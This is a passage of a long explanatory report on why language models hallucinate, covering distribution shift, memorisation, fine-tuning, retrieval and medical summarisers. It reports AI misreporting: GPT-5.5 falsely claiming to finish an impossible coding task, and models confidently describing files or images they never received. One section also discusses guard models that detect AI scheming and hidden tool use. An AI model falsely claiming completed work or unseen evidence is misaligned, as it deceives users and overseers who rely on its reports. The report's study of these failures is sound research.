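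The choice of tasks also affects which model ranks first. The research firm SemiAnalysis built the GDPx benchmark from 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. Lee had found a similar division in the older models, with GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164. The model with the best average would therefore be a poor choice for a buyer who mainly needs software.

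### Whether larger models and more varied data close the gap

Shift will probably matter less as models improve. Many of the weaknesses that Queen and Zou re-tested had faded in newer models, and some of them involved unusual inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that large-scale pretraining has generally made models more robust than earlier designs, although long inputs and conversations with many turns remain difficult.

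More varied training data should help. In the reweighting example, rare requests grew eightfold when they went from 5% to 40% of use. If they had made up 20% of the training data, they would only have doubled, and the model would have had more practice with them. But the theory in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* predicts that broader training improves results on tasks far from the usual ones and worsens them on typical tasks. A larger model may handle this trade-off better.

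*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested how model size and the variety of training data affect guard models, which check another model's behaviour for signs of harm or deception. The test cases were of kinds the guard models had not trained on. Larger guard models did consistently better. Adding more kinds of training data sometimes helped with kinds not in the training data, but that could happen because two datasets were similar. For example, training on one set of deceptive uses of software tools helped the models detect another.

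To test whether variety itself helps, the researchers trained one model on all the extra datasets except the one used for testing, and compared it with the combined results of models that had each received less varied data. The single model was much better at detecting hidden tool use and scheming (covertly working against instructions). On most of the other datasets, the two approaches caught similar shares of the harmful cases. Variety can therefore improve detection, but a developer cannot count on it to do so for any particular kind of unfamiliar input.

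It is also hard to know when the gap has closed. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, measured two families of models, OLMo2 and OPT, on several shifted test sets at different points during fine-tuning. After allowing for improvement on familiar data, they found no overall pattern in whether a model that improved on one shifted set also improved on the others. For some models, scores on two sets rose together, while for others one rose as the other fell. A good result on a single shifted test is therefore weak evidence about the next shift, and a company learns more by testing a sample of its own requests.

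### Monitoring for shift in a live system

A company that runs a chatbot has its users' prompts immediately but may never learn the right answers, so monitoring usually starts with the prompts. The company keeps a reference sample, for instance 1,000 prompts from before launch, and regularly compares it with 1,000 recent ones. Software can compare the words in the two samples, or it can convert each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning and compare those. It can also measure perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the new prompts. Two random samples from the same users always differ a little, so the software should raise an alert only when the difference exceeds that normal variation.

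Tamang and colleagues caution that researchers have not settled on the best methods for detecting shift in complex data. The LENS results show that the size of a measured shift is a poor guide to how much damage it does. Perplexity missed the shift between user groups, scoring it at 0.0075, slightly less than the 0.0086 between random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that hardly any prompt had high perplexity. MAUVE detected the shift between user groups but rated it as smaller than the shift over time, although the models lost twice as many comparisons under the user-group shift.

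Small groups of users are easy to overlook. If 0.5% of a service's users write in a language that the model handles badly, a sample of 1,000 prompts will contain about five of theirs. Even if the group doubles in size, the overall comparison will hardly change.

Comparing prompts also cannot detect when the right answers have changed, because people keep asking in the same words. The company instead has to keep an up-to-date list of facts that change, such as officeholders, prices and laws, and regularly test the model on them.

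The most reliable method is to have people check a sample of replies. In the reweighting example, a check of 200 replies would find about 7 errors when rare requests are 5% of use and about 26 when they are 40%, a difference too large to be chance. A rise in the error rate from 3.4% to 5% would add only about three errors, too few to distinguish from chance. Checking 100 common and 100 rare requests separately, then weighting the two estimated error rates by the current mix, is more informative. Using a language model to check replies costs less, but this method has known limitations, which Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge in their own use of GPT-4o.

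Model updates need a different check, in which the company can run a fixed set of its own questions before and after each update and compare the errors. The company has to keep the set private, or the answers may end up in training data. Because the questions stay the same, the check shows changes in the model but not in its users.

Users also change how they use a model in response to its answers. In the sample of WildChat prompts that Seegmiller and Preum read, later prompts tended to be longer and to give more detailed instructions about format, which may reflect what people had learned to expect. Other users may stop asking. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 requests are rare, and half of the people who send them give up because the answers are so often wrong. That leaves 800 requests, 200 of them rare. The company's measured error rate falls from 13.2% to 9% although the model has not improved,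 because many of the people it served worst are no longer counted.

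## How reducing one failure can increase another

A company that finds too many errors on rare requests might restrict its model to statements from approved text, or fine-tune it on the missing facts. A company worried about copying might remove text that the model has memorised. Each remedy can make another failure worse.

### Avoiding errors by saying less

A model that only repeated true training text would avoid making things up, but it couldn't say anything new. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study this tension as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*. An opponent chooses a set of valid strings from a known list of candidate sets and reveals its members one at a time, eventually showing them all. After each one, the learner must output a valid string it has not yet seen. The learner gets no feedback on whether its outputs are valid, and it succeeds if it eventually stops making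 mistakes.

The game also works with whole numbers in place of sentences. Suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers, including negative ones, and every set that contains all the numbers from some starting point upwards. The learner has seen every number from −5 to 20. The true set may start at −5 or have no start at all, and no finite number of examples can prove that it has none. The learner can still name a valid new number every time by choosing one higher than any it has seen. But it then never names a new number below −5, even if all of them are valid.

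Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can succeed for every countable list of candidates, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their method keeps a chain of candidates that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before (*On Characterizations for Language Generation*, 2024). The true set eventually joins the chain, and every candidate after it in the chain is contained in it. The learner therefore makes errors early on, when its candidate is too broad, and later avoids them by moving to narrower sets.

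Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a learner could avoid errors and also have breadth, which they define as the ability to produce every valid string it has not seen. A learner cannot do both in the number game. If the true set starts at −5, the learner must eventually rule out −6 to avoid errors. The opponent then shows −6, waits until the learner rules out −7, shows −7, and so on. If this continues forever, the opponent reveals every whole number, so all of them are valid, but the learner has repeatedly ruled out infinitely many of them.

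They prove the same for most interesting collections, and for any generator that writes one token at a time. A generator with both properties would reveal the true set, but Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that examples alone are usually not enough to identify it. Letting the learner miss a finite number of valid strings does not help if its range of outputs must also eventually stop changing. However, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites a method by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei that, for any countable list, eventually makes no errors and still covers at least half of the valid strings.

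The impossibility result depends on the learner seeing only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the learner also sees invalid strings labelled as such, it can achieve both goals for every countable list. Post-training provides some such feedback, but the proof assumes an unlimited supply of correct labels, and a human rater often cannot tell whether an obscure birthday is right. The game does not allow abstention. If it did, the learner could avoid every error by always abstaining, but it would give up breadth.

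### Going beyond the training text

The singleton theorem applies to calibrated models, which leaves open whether a badly calibrated model could avoid hallucination. *Innovation*, the theoretical paper mentioned earlier, concludes that it could do so only if it also stopped producing new statements. The paper defines a model's innovation rate as the probability that its output is a statement absent from the training text.

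Suppose that at most 1,000 of the million plausible statements outside the training text are true, and that all million are equally likely to be true. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the million, at least 99.9% of it falls on false statements. If it puts all its probability on one statement, that statement has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. However the model divides its probability among the million, at least 99.9% falls on false statements on average. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model still produces statements outside that text. Replying "I don't know" avoids the problem if the phrase appears in the training text, because it then does not count as new.

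The result depends mainly on the assumption that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, which is roughly true of birthdays but not of sums. The framework also defines truth only by the source of the training text. If that source is Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct.

The paper's experiment used very simple models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. People and language models judged whether each output could be a review. The failure rate closely followed the innovation rate, but this is weak evidence about a chatbot's factual claims because the judges assessed whether the text read like a review.

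Panigrahi and colleagues drop the requirement, which no chatbot meets, that the learner eventually stop making errors, and let it make errors forever at a limited rate. Some collections that were impossible then become possible, and for any error rate there is a collection that requires at least that rate. But allowing more errors does not always let the learner cover more of the valid strings. For one collection, it can cover only a vanishing share of them, however often it is allowed to be wrong. These collections are uncountable, meaning their members cannot be put in a numbered list. The sets of strings that computer programs can recognise are countable, so it is unclear how much these results matter for real models.

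### Why rare cases require memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, shows that a classifier can lose accuracy by memorising too little. He counts a training label as memorised if the model gets that example right after training on it, but would probably get it wrong if trained without it.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 photographs to name bird species. Three quarters of all bird photographs show common species, and the rest show the two kinds in the table. The classifier recognises a species if at least one training photograph shows it, and otherwise always gets it wrong.

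| Kind of species | Number of species | Share of all photographs, per species | Species that appear exactly once in training | Accuracy gained by memorising those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 200 | 0.1% | About 74 | 7.4 points |
| Very rare | 5,000 | 0.001% | About 50 | 0.05 points |

Memorising the 50 very rare species is almost useless. But the training data contain one photograph of each species in either group, so the classifier cannot distinguish the species worth memorising from the rest. It has to memorise all 124 to gain the 7.4 points. If the photographs were medical records, it would be storing details of 50 patients with almost no benefit to anyone else.

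In Feldman's illustration, 50,000 training examples come from 50,000 categories. The second most common category is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their category. The best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these examples does about 7 percentage points worse.

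Feldman cites results from differential privacy, which prevents a model from memorising individual labels. In one comparison, differential privacy reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Later researchers found support for the theory in image classification, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports the first test of it on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how well the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

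### What a model loses when memorisation is suppressed

Feldman's theorem is about labels, but the argument seems even stronger for arbitrary facts. A model can't work out the schoolteacher's birthday from other people's birthdays, whereas a photograph of a rare bird at least resembles photographs of other birds. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measured how removing memorised text from OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, affects its recall of facts.

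Their method splits some of the model's weights into components and estimates how much a small change to each would affect predictions, averaged over many texts. This average is large for components used across many texts and small for those that matter only for reciting one passage. The researchers removed the components with the smallest averages from three of the model's layers, then compared the edited model's accuracy with the original's.

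| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts closed-book | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives, the least common kind of fact, but hardly changed on countries' largest cities. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

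The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. However, general damage would not explain why the model could still answer questions from a supplied text but not from memory. Merullo and colleagues suggest that recall and arithmetic use narrow, specialised parts of the weights, whether or not the model has memorised a particular example. Because the experiment changed a finished model, it does not show whether a model that memorised less from the start would lose as much. Removing 10,000 copies of a software licence from the training data, for instance, is unlikely to remove many facts.

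Removing duplicates could still leave a model knowing fewer facts, because the repetition that makes it recite a text also helps it retain the facts in that text. Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination in some small models by repeating a few training examples, and they argue that their results challenge the practice of removing duplicates everywhere. They also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, which would reduce the breadth of its output.

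### When a familiar association overrides the question

Memorised material can cause errors when a question resembles a familiar one but has a different answer. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in the GSM8K benchmark. The models they tested, now several generations old, did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

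Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a related weakness in newer models. In their example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which is usually good advice for such a short distance, but the car has to be there to be washed.

In a larger test, the researchers paired scientists with similar careers. For each pair, they wrote a description that fitted both scientists, followed by one fact that ruled one out. The models had to choose between the two names without web search. The researchers also asked each model about the relevant facts separately, to check whether it knew them.

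| Model | Errors, low reasoning effort | Errors, high reasoning effort | Share of low-effort errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 78% |

Most of the low-effort errors were therefore not due to missing facts. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and effort made no errors. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate may not be comparable with the others.

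Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that are common in the training data, but they could not inspect that data. They think the cause is a specific link, such as the one between a scientist and a particular award. A simple preference for famous names does not explain the results, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

A second test had 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Some of the marking is debatable. For example, a model is marked wrong if it chooses to walk up and speak to a theatre's projection operator during a show instead of sending a message.

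These errors are also hard to detect. On the scientist questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.528 for Llama 3.1 8B, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, because the model was often confident in its wrong answers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests, so the error rates are not current. The large improvements in Claude and DeepSeek at higher effort suggest that the weakness can shrink considerably without the models being given new facts.

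### Teaching a model new facts

Fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks can make it lose facts it already had, even though it seems an obvious way to reduce hallucination. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They first asked the model each question many times with different example prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on question-and-answer sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

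The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test fell in a nearly straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the whole fine-tuning set made up of known examples that the model now answers correctly, u is the same share for unknown examples, and accuracy is in per cent. Suppose half the set is unknown. When the model has learned 90% of the known half and 20% of the unknown half, the formula gives an accuracy of 39.4%. When it has learned all of both halves, accuracy is 36.4%. Stopping early therefore avoids most of the harm, but the model then learns few of the new facts.

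Training to completion on unknown facts alone did far more damage. The model's accuracy on other facts it had always got right before fell to 55.8%, compared with 98.4% after the same amount of training on well-known facts. Leaving out unknown facts prevents this, but the model did better overall after training on facts it had got right only some of the time than after training on only the best-known ones.

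Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 8 billion weights. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists other studies that found it in long answers and in individual claims. Kaplan and colleagues also tested ways to prevent it, and the table gives their results for the smallest Qwen model. "Old facts" are facts the model knew well that were not in the fine-tuning data.

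| Fine-tuning method | New facts learned | Old facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 78% |
| Changing only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |
| Self-distillation | About 93% or more | 91% |
| Standard, with no new facts in the data | Not applicable | 96% |

In self-distillation, the developer first trains the model briefly on known facts so that it learns the question format, and keeps a frozen copy. The developer then trains the model on all the facts, adding a penalty whenever its probabilities move away from the copy's. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2.

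The researchers also tested why forgetting happens. New facts seem to interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. When the new facts concerned invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", the model began to make errors about real cities such as Milan, but when the places had random codes for names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Two other theories are that the model runs out of room and that training on unfamiliar answers teaches it to guess. If either were right, the form of the new names should not matter. A company that trains a model on thousands of new customers with ordinary names may therefore risk more forgetting than one that trains it on the same number of product codes.

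The harm was smaller with more typical fine-tuning data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and replies, the small Qwen model's accuracy on old facts was 2.6 points lower than at the start. With self-distillation it was 3.1 points higher, and the model's replies were slightly better too.

### Which trade-offs are firm

Only the limit on breadth and Feldman's result for classifiers have been proved, and neither proof quantifies how much a chatbot must lose. Better models have improved on both sides of the first trade-off. The AA-Omniscience results show that the newest models can give far more right answers than wrong ones, but developers still have to choose how often a model should abstain.

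The evidence that suppressing memorisation also removes rare facts comes from one edited model, though Feldman's argument gives a reason to expect the same elsewhere. Better training has reduced forgetting during fine-tuning more than it has reduced the other trade-offs, at least in small models. Some models make fewer errors from familiar associations when they reason more, and these errors almost disappear when the prompt contains the relevant facts.

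## How search, documents and long conversations change the error rate

When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models' errors about them almost disappeared. But the researchers had picked exactly the right text. A product has to find that text, usually by searching the web or a company's files, and a search can add errors as well as remove them.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

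Retrieval means finding text that bears on a question and putting it in the model's prompt. Suppose the village schoolteacher's name was Mary Hughes, and a user of the family-history service asks when she was born. The system goes through five steps, and each can go wrong:

1. The model writes a search query. If it searches for "Mary Hughes born" and leaves out the village, the results will cover every Mary Hughes.
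2. Search software compares the query with an index of documents, by matching words or by comparing numbers that represent meaning, and ranks the results. It won't find the obituary if the newspaper's archive holds only scanned pictures of the pages.
3. The system selects a few passages from the results. It may choose a biography of a novelist with the same name.
4. The model reads the passages as part of its prompt. It may receive only a two-line extract that stops before the date.
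5. The model writes the answer. It may give the date of the funeral as the date of birth, or add a detail from its weights and cite the obituary for it.

When a search finds nothing, the model makes fewer errors if it abstains than if it guesses. Suppose the service gets 1,000 such questions. It finds the right passage for 800, a passage about the wrong person for 100, and nothing for the other 100. The model misreports 5% of the right passages, which makes 40 errors, and repeats what it reads in all 100 wrong ones, which makes another 100. If it abstains when it finds nothing, the total is 140 errors. If it guesses, nearly all of those guesses will be wrong, and the total rises to about 240. A perfect search would still leave 50 errors, because the model would misreport 5% of 1,000 right passages.

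A wrong source can also make an error harder to detect. If the search returns the novelist's biography every time, ten attempts at the question will produce the same false date, and semantic entropy will be zero. The link beside the date also makes it look more trustworthy to the user.

### What search changed on HalluHard

HalluHard, a benchmark released in February 2026, measures errors in answers that must cite their sources. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A language model writes two follow-up questions to each, so every conversation has three turns.

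The researchers used 100 opening questions each for law, research and medicine, and sampled up to five claims from every answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject. A judging program searched the web for each cited source, opened the full text, including PDFs, and checked whether the source existed and whether it supported the claim. For programming, it judged 600 whole answers and marked as hallucinated any that contained an invented installation step, import or function call.

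The table shows results for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search. The law, research and medicine rows give the share of claims that failed, and the programming row gives the share of answers that failed.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2-thinking, from memory | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
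| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average error rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. The largest gains were in research and medicine, where both models had done worst without search. Two of the eight results got slightly worse with search: GPT-5.2-thinking in law and Claude Opus 4.5 in programming. With about 1,500 claims and 600 answers, differences of two or three percentage points could easily be chance, so these two results are better evidence that search didn't help than that it did harm. Most of Claude Opus 4.5's increase in programming came from Elixir, where its error rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%.

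For the research questions, the benchmark also separates claims that cite false references from claims that cite real sources that do not support them. Subtracting the rate of false references from the total rate gives the share of claims in the second group.

| Model | False reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
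| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Search removed most of the false references for both models. This accounted for almost all of GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement, but nearly half of its claims still cited a real source that did not support them. A reader who only checks that the cited papers exist would miss those errors.

One cause is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model may then know a paper's title and abstract but have to guess the details. In the study, Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT, which more often found research papers. Claude's lower rate may therefore come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read. A specialist might prefer citations to the original research, even though GPT reported it less reliably.

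More reasoning had mixed effects. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. GPT-5.2 also cited more distinct sources as its reasoning effort rose, from 647 to 920. A longer answer can contain more false claims even when the rate per claim falls.

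### What the judge counts as an error

HalluHard's judge marked a reference as false if any detail was wrong, such as the year of a real court case, and a claim as unsupported if the source backed only part of it. Some of the claims it failed would therefore be true but carelessly cited, so HalluHard's rates are not the share of claims that are factually false.

Another rule lowers the rates by not counting a hallucination when a website blocked the judge from opening a source. The judge also could not open the links that Gemini's search returned, so the researchers tested Gemini only without search. The judge is itself a language model, so it can misread a source just as the tested models can.

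The questions are deliberately difficult, and having to cite every factual statement gives a model many chances to fail. Everyday questions would probably produce lower error rates. Anthropic and OpenAI released the two models in late 2025 and have since replaced them, so the gap in error rates between answering from memory and answering with search may have changed.

### Obscure subjects and invented ones

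Search is most useful for subjects that rarely appear in a model's training data, and a second HalluHard experiment suggests that models are especially likely to guess about those subjects. The researchers wrote 350 short questions. Some were about real but little-known things, such as artworks shown in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others had the same wording but were about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up. For example, "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar is a real artwork, and "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte is an invented one.

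The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the real ones. The researchers suggest that obscure real items leave some trace in the training data, which prompts models to attempt an answer, while invented items leave none. This fits how Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by a little-known researcher but invented an answer for a famous one.

The models that Dasu and colleagues tested were much less cautious about invented software packages, but they were asked to produce finished work, whereas the models in HalluHard were asked for a fact. A model that declines to give the size of a non-existent painting may still use a non-existent package when asked to build a website.

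Search systems have more trouble with obscure items. The answer may be on only one web page, so a single bad query can miss it, and the model then tends to guess.

### Later turns and long sessions

In HalluHard, error rates in law, research and medicine rose as the conversation went on. The model receives the whole conversation again before each answer, so a false citation in its first answer becomes part of the text it works from in the second. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 false first-turn references in later turns, GPT-5.2-thinking repeated 19 of 152, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

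Repeated references are thus a minority of the errors, although an early mistake can also mislead a model without reappearing word for word. Alternatively, the follow-up questions may have been harder, because the model that wrote them had instructions to be specific. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by replacing a wrong first answer with a correct one and then asking the same follow-up question.

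In programming, the rates fell in later turns. Those conversations tended to start with a request to build a whole program and move on to fixing one function, which left less room for invention. The risk in a long conversation therefore depends on whether the later questions are narrower or more demanding, and whether the earlier answers were right.

Models can also lose information in very long sessions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session fills the window, the software usually replaces the earlier part with a summary. OpenAI says each summary can leave out why an earlier repair failed or how a component behaves. Its GPT-6 Astra model can therefore keep notes that carry over from one window to the next in Codex, the company's coding agent. Notes preserve more detail than repeated summaries, but any mistakes in them would carry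 over too.

### Legal research tools

Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading AI tools for lawyers and found that they hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time (*Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2025). These tools connect a model to a database of real cases, which should make false references rare. Voss (2026) still quotes the same range for legal AI in *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate*.

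The upper figure matches the 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search on HalluHard's legal questions, but Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers, while HalluHard counts single claims. For the same tool, the rate per answer is usually higher than the rate per claim. The questions and the marking also differed, so we cannot tell from these numbers whether a general model with web search does better or worse than a specialised legal product.

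The range is also dated, because it describes products built on earlier models. A law firm choosing a tool now would learn more by testing it on questions from its own practice and having a lawyer read the cases it cites.

### A hospital records assistant

Summarising a patient's record should be easier than open web research, because the hospital already holds the right documents. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues on Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' notes. The researchers evaluated 706 of its summaries from 445 patient encounters across a health system with seven hospitals.

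They built an automatic detector that split each summary into statements and looked for hallucinations. They used 30 summaries to develop it and five to check it against physicians' judgements. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 statements in the remaining 671 summaries. The "twelve percent" in the headline is a share of statements, not of summaries or patients. An average summary contained about 60 statements, and the detector flagged about seven of them.

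The detector agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of the 295 statements in the five test summaries, so they disagreed on nine. If it made mistakes at the same rate elsewhere, the true figure could be from about 9%, if all the disagreements were false alarms, to about 15%, if they were all missed errors. Five summaries are a small sample, and the detector may have done worse on other kinds of patient. The single percentage also gives equal weight to errors that differ greatly in importance, such as a wrong dose and a wrong day for a routine visit.

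The tool used on average only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. This is not necessarily a fault, though Yesil Science calls it cherry-picking, because hospital notes often repeat one another and many have no bearing on the current illness. But the tool may leave out the one note that records an allergy, and the hallucination rate would not reflect that omission because it covers only what the summary contains.

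When the tool summarised the same record twice, only 37.9% of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning. Some of the differences could be harmless choices about what to include, but two doctors who open the same record may learn different things about the patient.

Another pilot of AI-drafted hospital summaries had a different pattern of errors. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that missing information was the most common problem, at 25%, followed by factual mistakes at 20% and made-up content at only 2%. Many of the gaps involved events after the software had written its overnight draft, or laboratory results stored outside the clinical notes. A better language model would not have filled those gaps, because the information never reached it. The 2% cannot be compared with the 11.79% without a common definition of an error, but the two results suggest hospitals should count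 omissions separately from false statements.

### False statements in the supplied text

A model that reports a document accurately can still mislead the reader if the document is wrong. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that put more than a million prompts to nine leading language models. The prompts contained false medical claims, which the models could repeat as true when the claims appeared in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions about health.

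This error comes from the supplied text, so a model without that text might have avoided it. For example, a chatbot might give the right advice about a drug from memory but the wrong advice after reading a discharge note that contains a mistake. The wrong advice would count as grounded under the definition used here, because the note supports it. A check like HalluHard's, which compares a claim with its source, would pass it.

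Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that chatbots elaborated on false medical details, and that a simple warning in the prompt meaningfully reduced the problem. How strong the warning should be depends on the task. Someone asking for treatment advice wants the model to question doubtful details in a medical note, while a clerk who asks for a list of the note's contents needs any mistake reported as written, preferably with a remark that it looks wrong.

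### When the document does not contain the answer

Models may also invent an answer that the supplied text lacks. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* used 204 questions to test whether models would make up evidence for a figure that was not in a long document. In August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it worked as an agent, so its score is hard to compare with the others.

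The instructions in the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* reports a September 2026 test by a marketplace for AI services. The testers made pairs of web pages that were identical except that one lacked a value, such as the current price. Both pages contained a plausible but wrong substitute, such as "Was $493.00". A model had to return the value from one page and leave the field blank for the other, so it could not do well by leaving every field blank.

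Telling 16 models not to guess cut the share of invented values from 70.7% to 20.2%. With the instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash invented a value on one of 36 pages and Solar Pro 4 on 19. The testers ran each model only once, so small differences between models mean little, but the overall effect is too large to be chance. The models could evidently recognise that many of the values were missing, but filled them in anyway unless told not to.

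### Files and images that never arrived

Sometimes the whole document is missing. Hetzscholdt's October 2026 essay *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, which is credited to Claude, lists several ways this can happen. An upload can fail, a PDF can contain only scanned images without readable text, the software can cut a file off at a length limit, or a link can lead to a login page. The software often passes on the empty or garbled input without an error message. The model can still write a convincing summary of a contract, for example, using the file's name, the user's request and its general knowledge of such documents.

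In 2025 OpenAI tested a similar case by removing the images from prompts that asked about them. According to Hetzscholdt, its o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and the newer GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Some of those answers could have been right by luck, for example if a question about a chart had only two plausible answers. Even a correct guess misleads the user by implying that the model examined the image.

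According to the essay, the improvement came from training models to abstain, but progress has been uneven. In an outside test, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts.

When a file is missing, the model's answer can also mislead the user without containing a false sentence. For example, a report on a company's sales could be accurate for the eleven months the model received but not mention that the December file was missing.

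An instruction not to guess helps only if the model can detect that something is missing, and it may not be able to when the software cuts a file off halfway. Hetzscholdt therefore recommends that systems report what they read. The upload software could count the pages and words it extracted and show the totals to both the model and the user, who would notice if a 60-page contract had yielded 200 words. Requiring the model to quote the document also helps, because ordinary software can check whether the quoted words occur in the file. That check would catch a quotation from a document that never arrived, but not a real quotation that the model has misinterpreted.

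### Errors that the right document does not correct

Supplying text to a model helps most with missing or outdated facts, as when an obituary gives a schoolteacher's birthday or today's news names a new head of government. It helps much less when the model misreports what it has read, when the source is wrong, or when the model has to draw a conclusion that no document states.

The last kind can make up most of the errors that remain once the simpler ones are gone. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on seven kinds of medical task. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than to gaps in knowledge. For example, a model might attribute a rash to a drug even though the record shows that the rash appeared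 the day before the first dose. Another search would not correct this error, because it would return the same dates.

Asking a model to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons that Kim and colleagues made. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for models specialised in medicine. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a medical model will reason better about a patient's record than a general one. The comparison does not show that medical training did harm, because the specialised models may have been smaller or older.

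## How errors build up when a model acts

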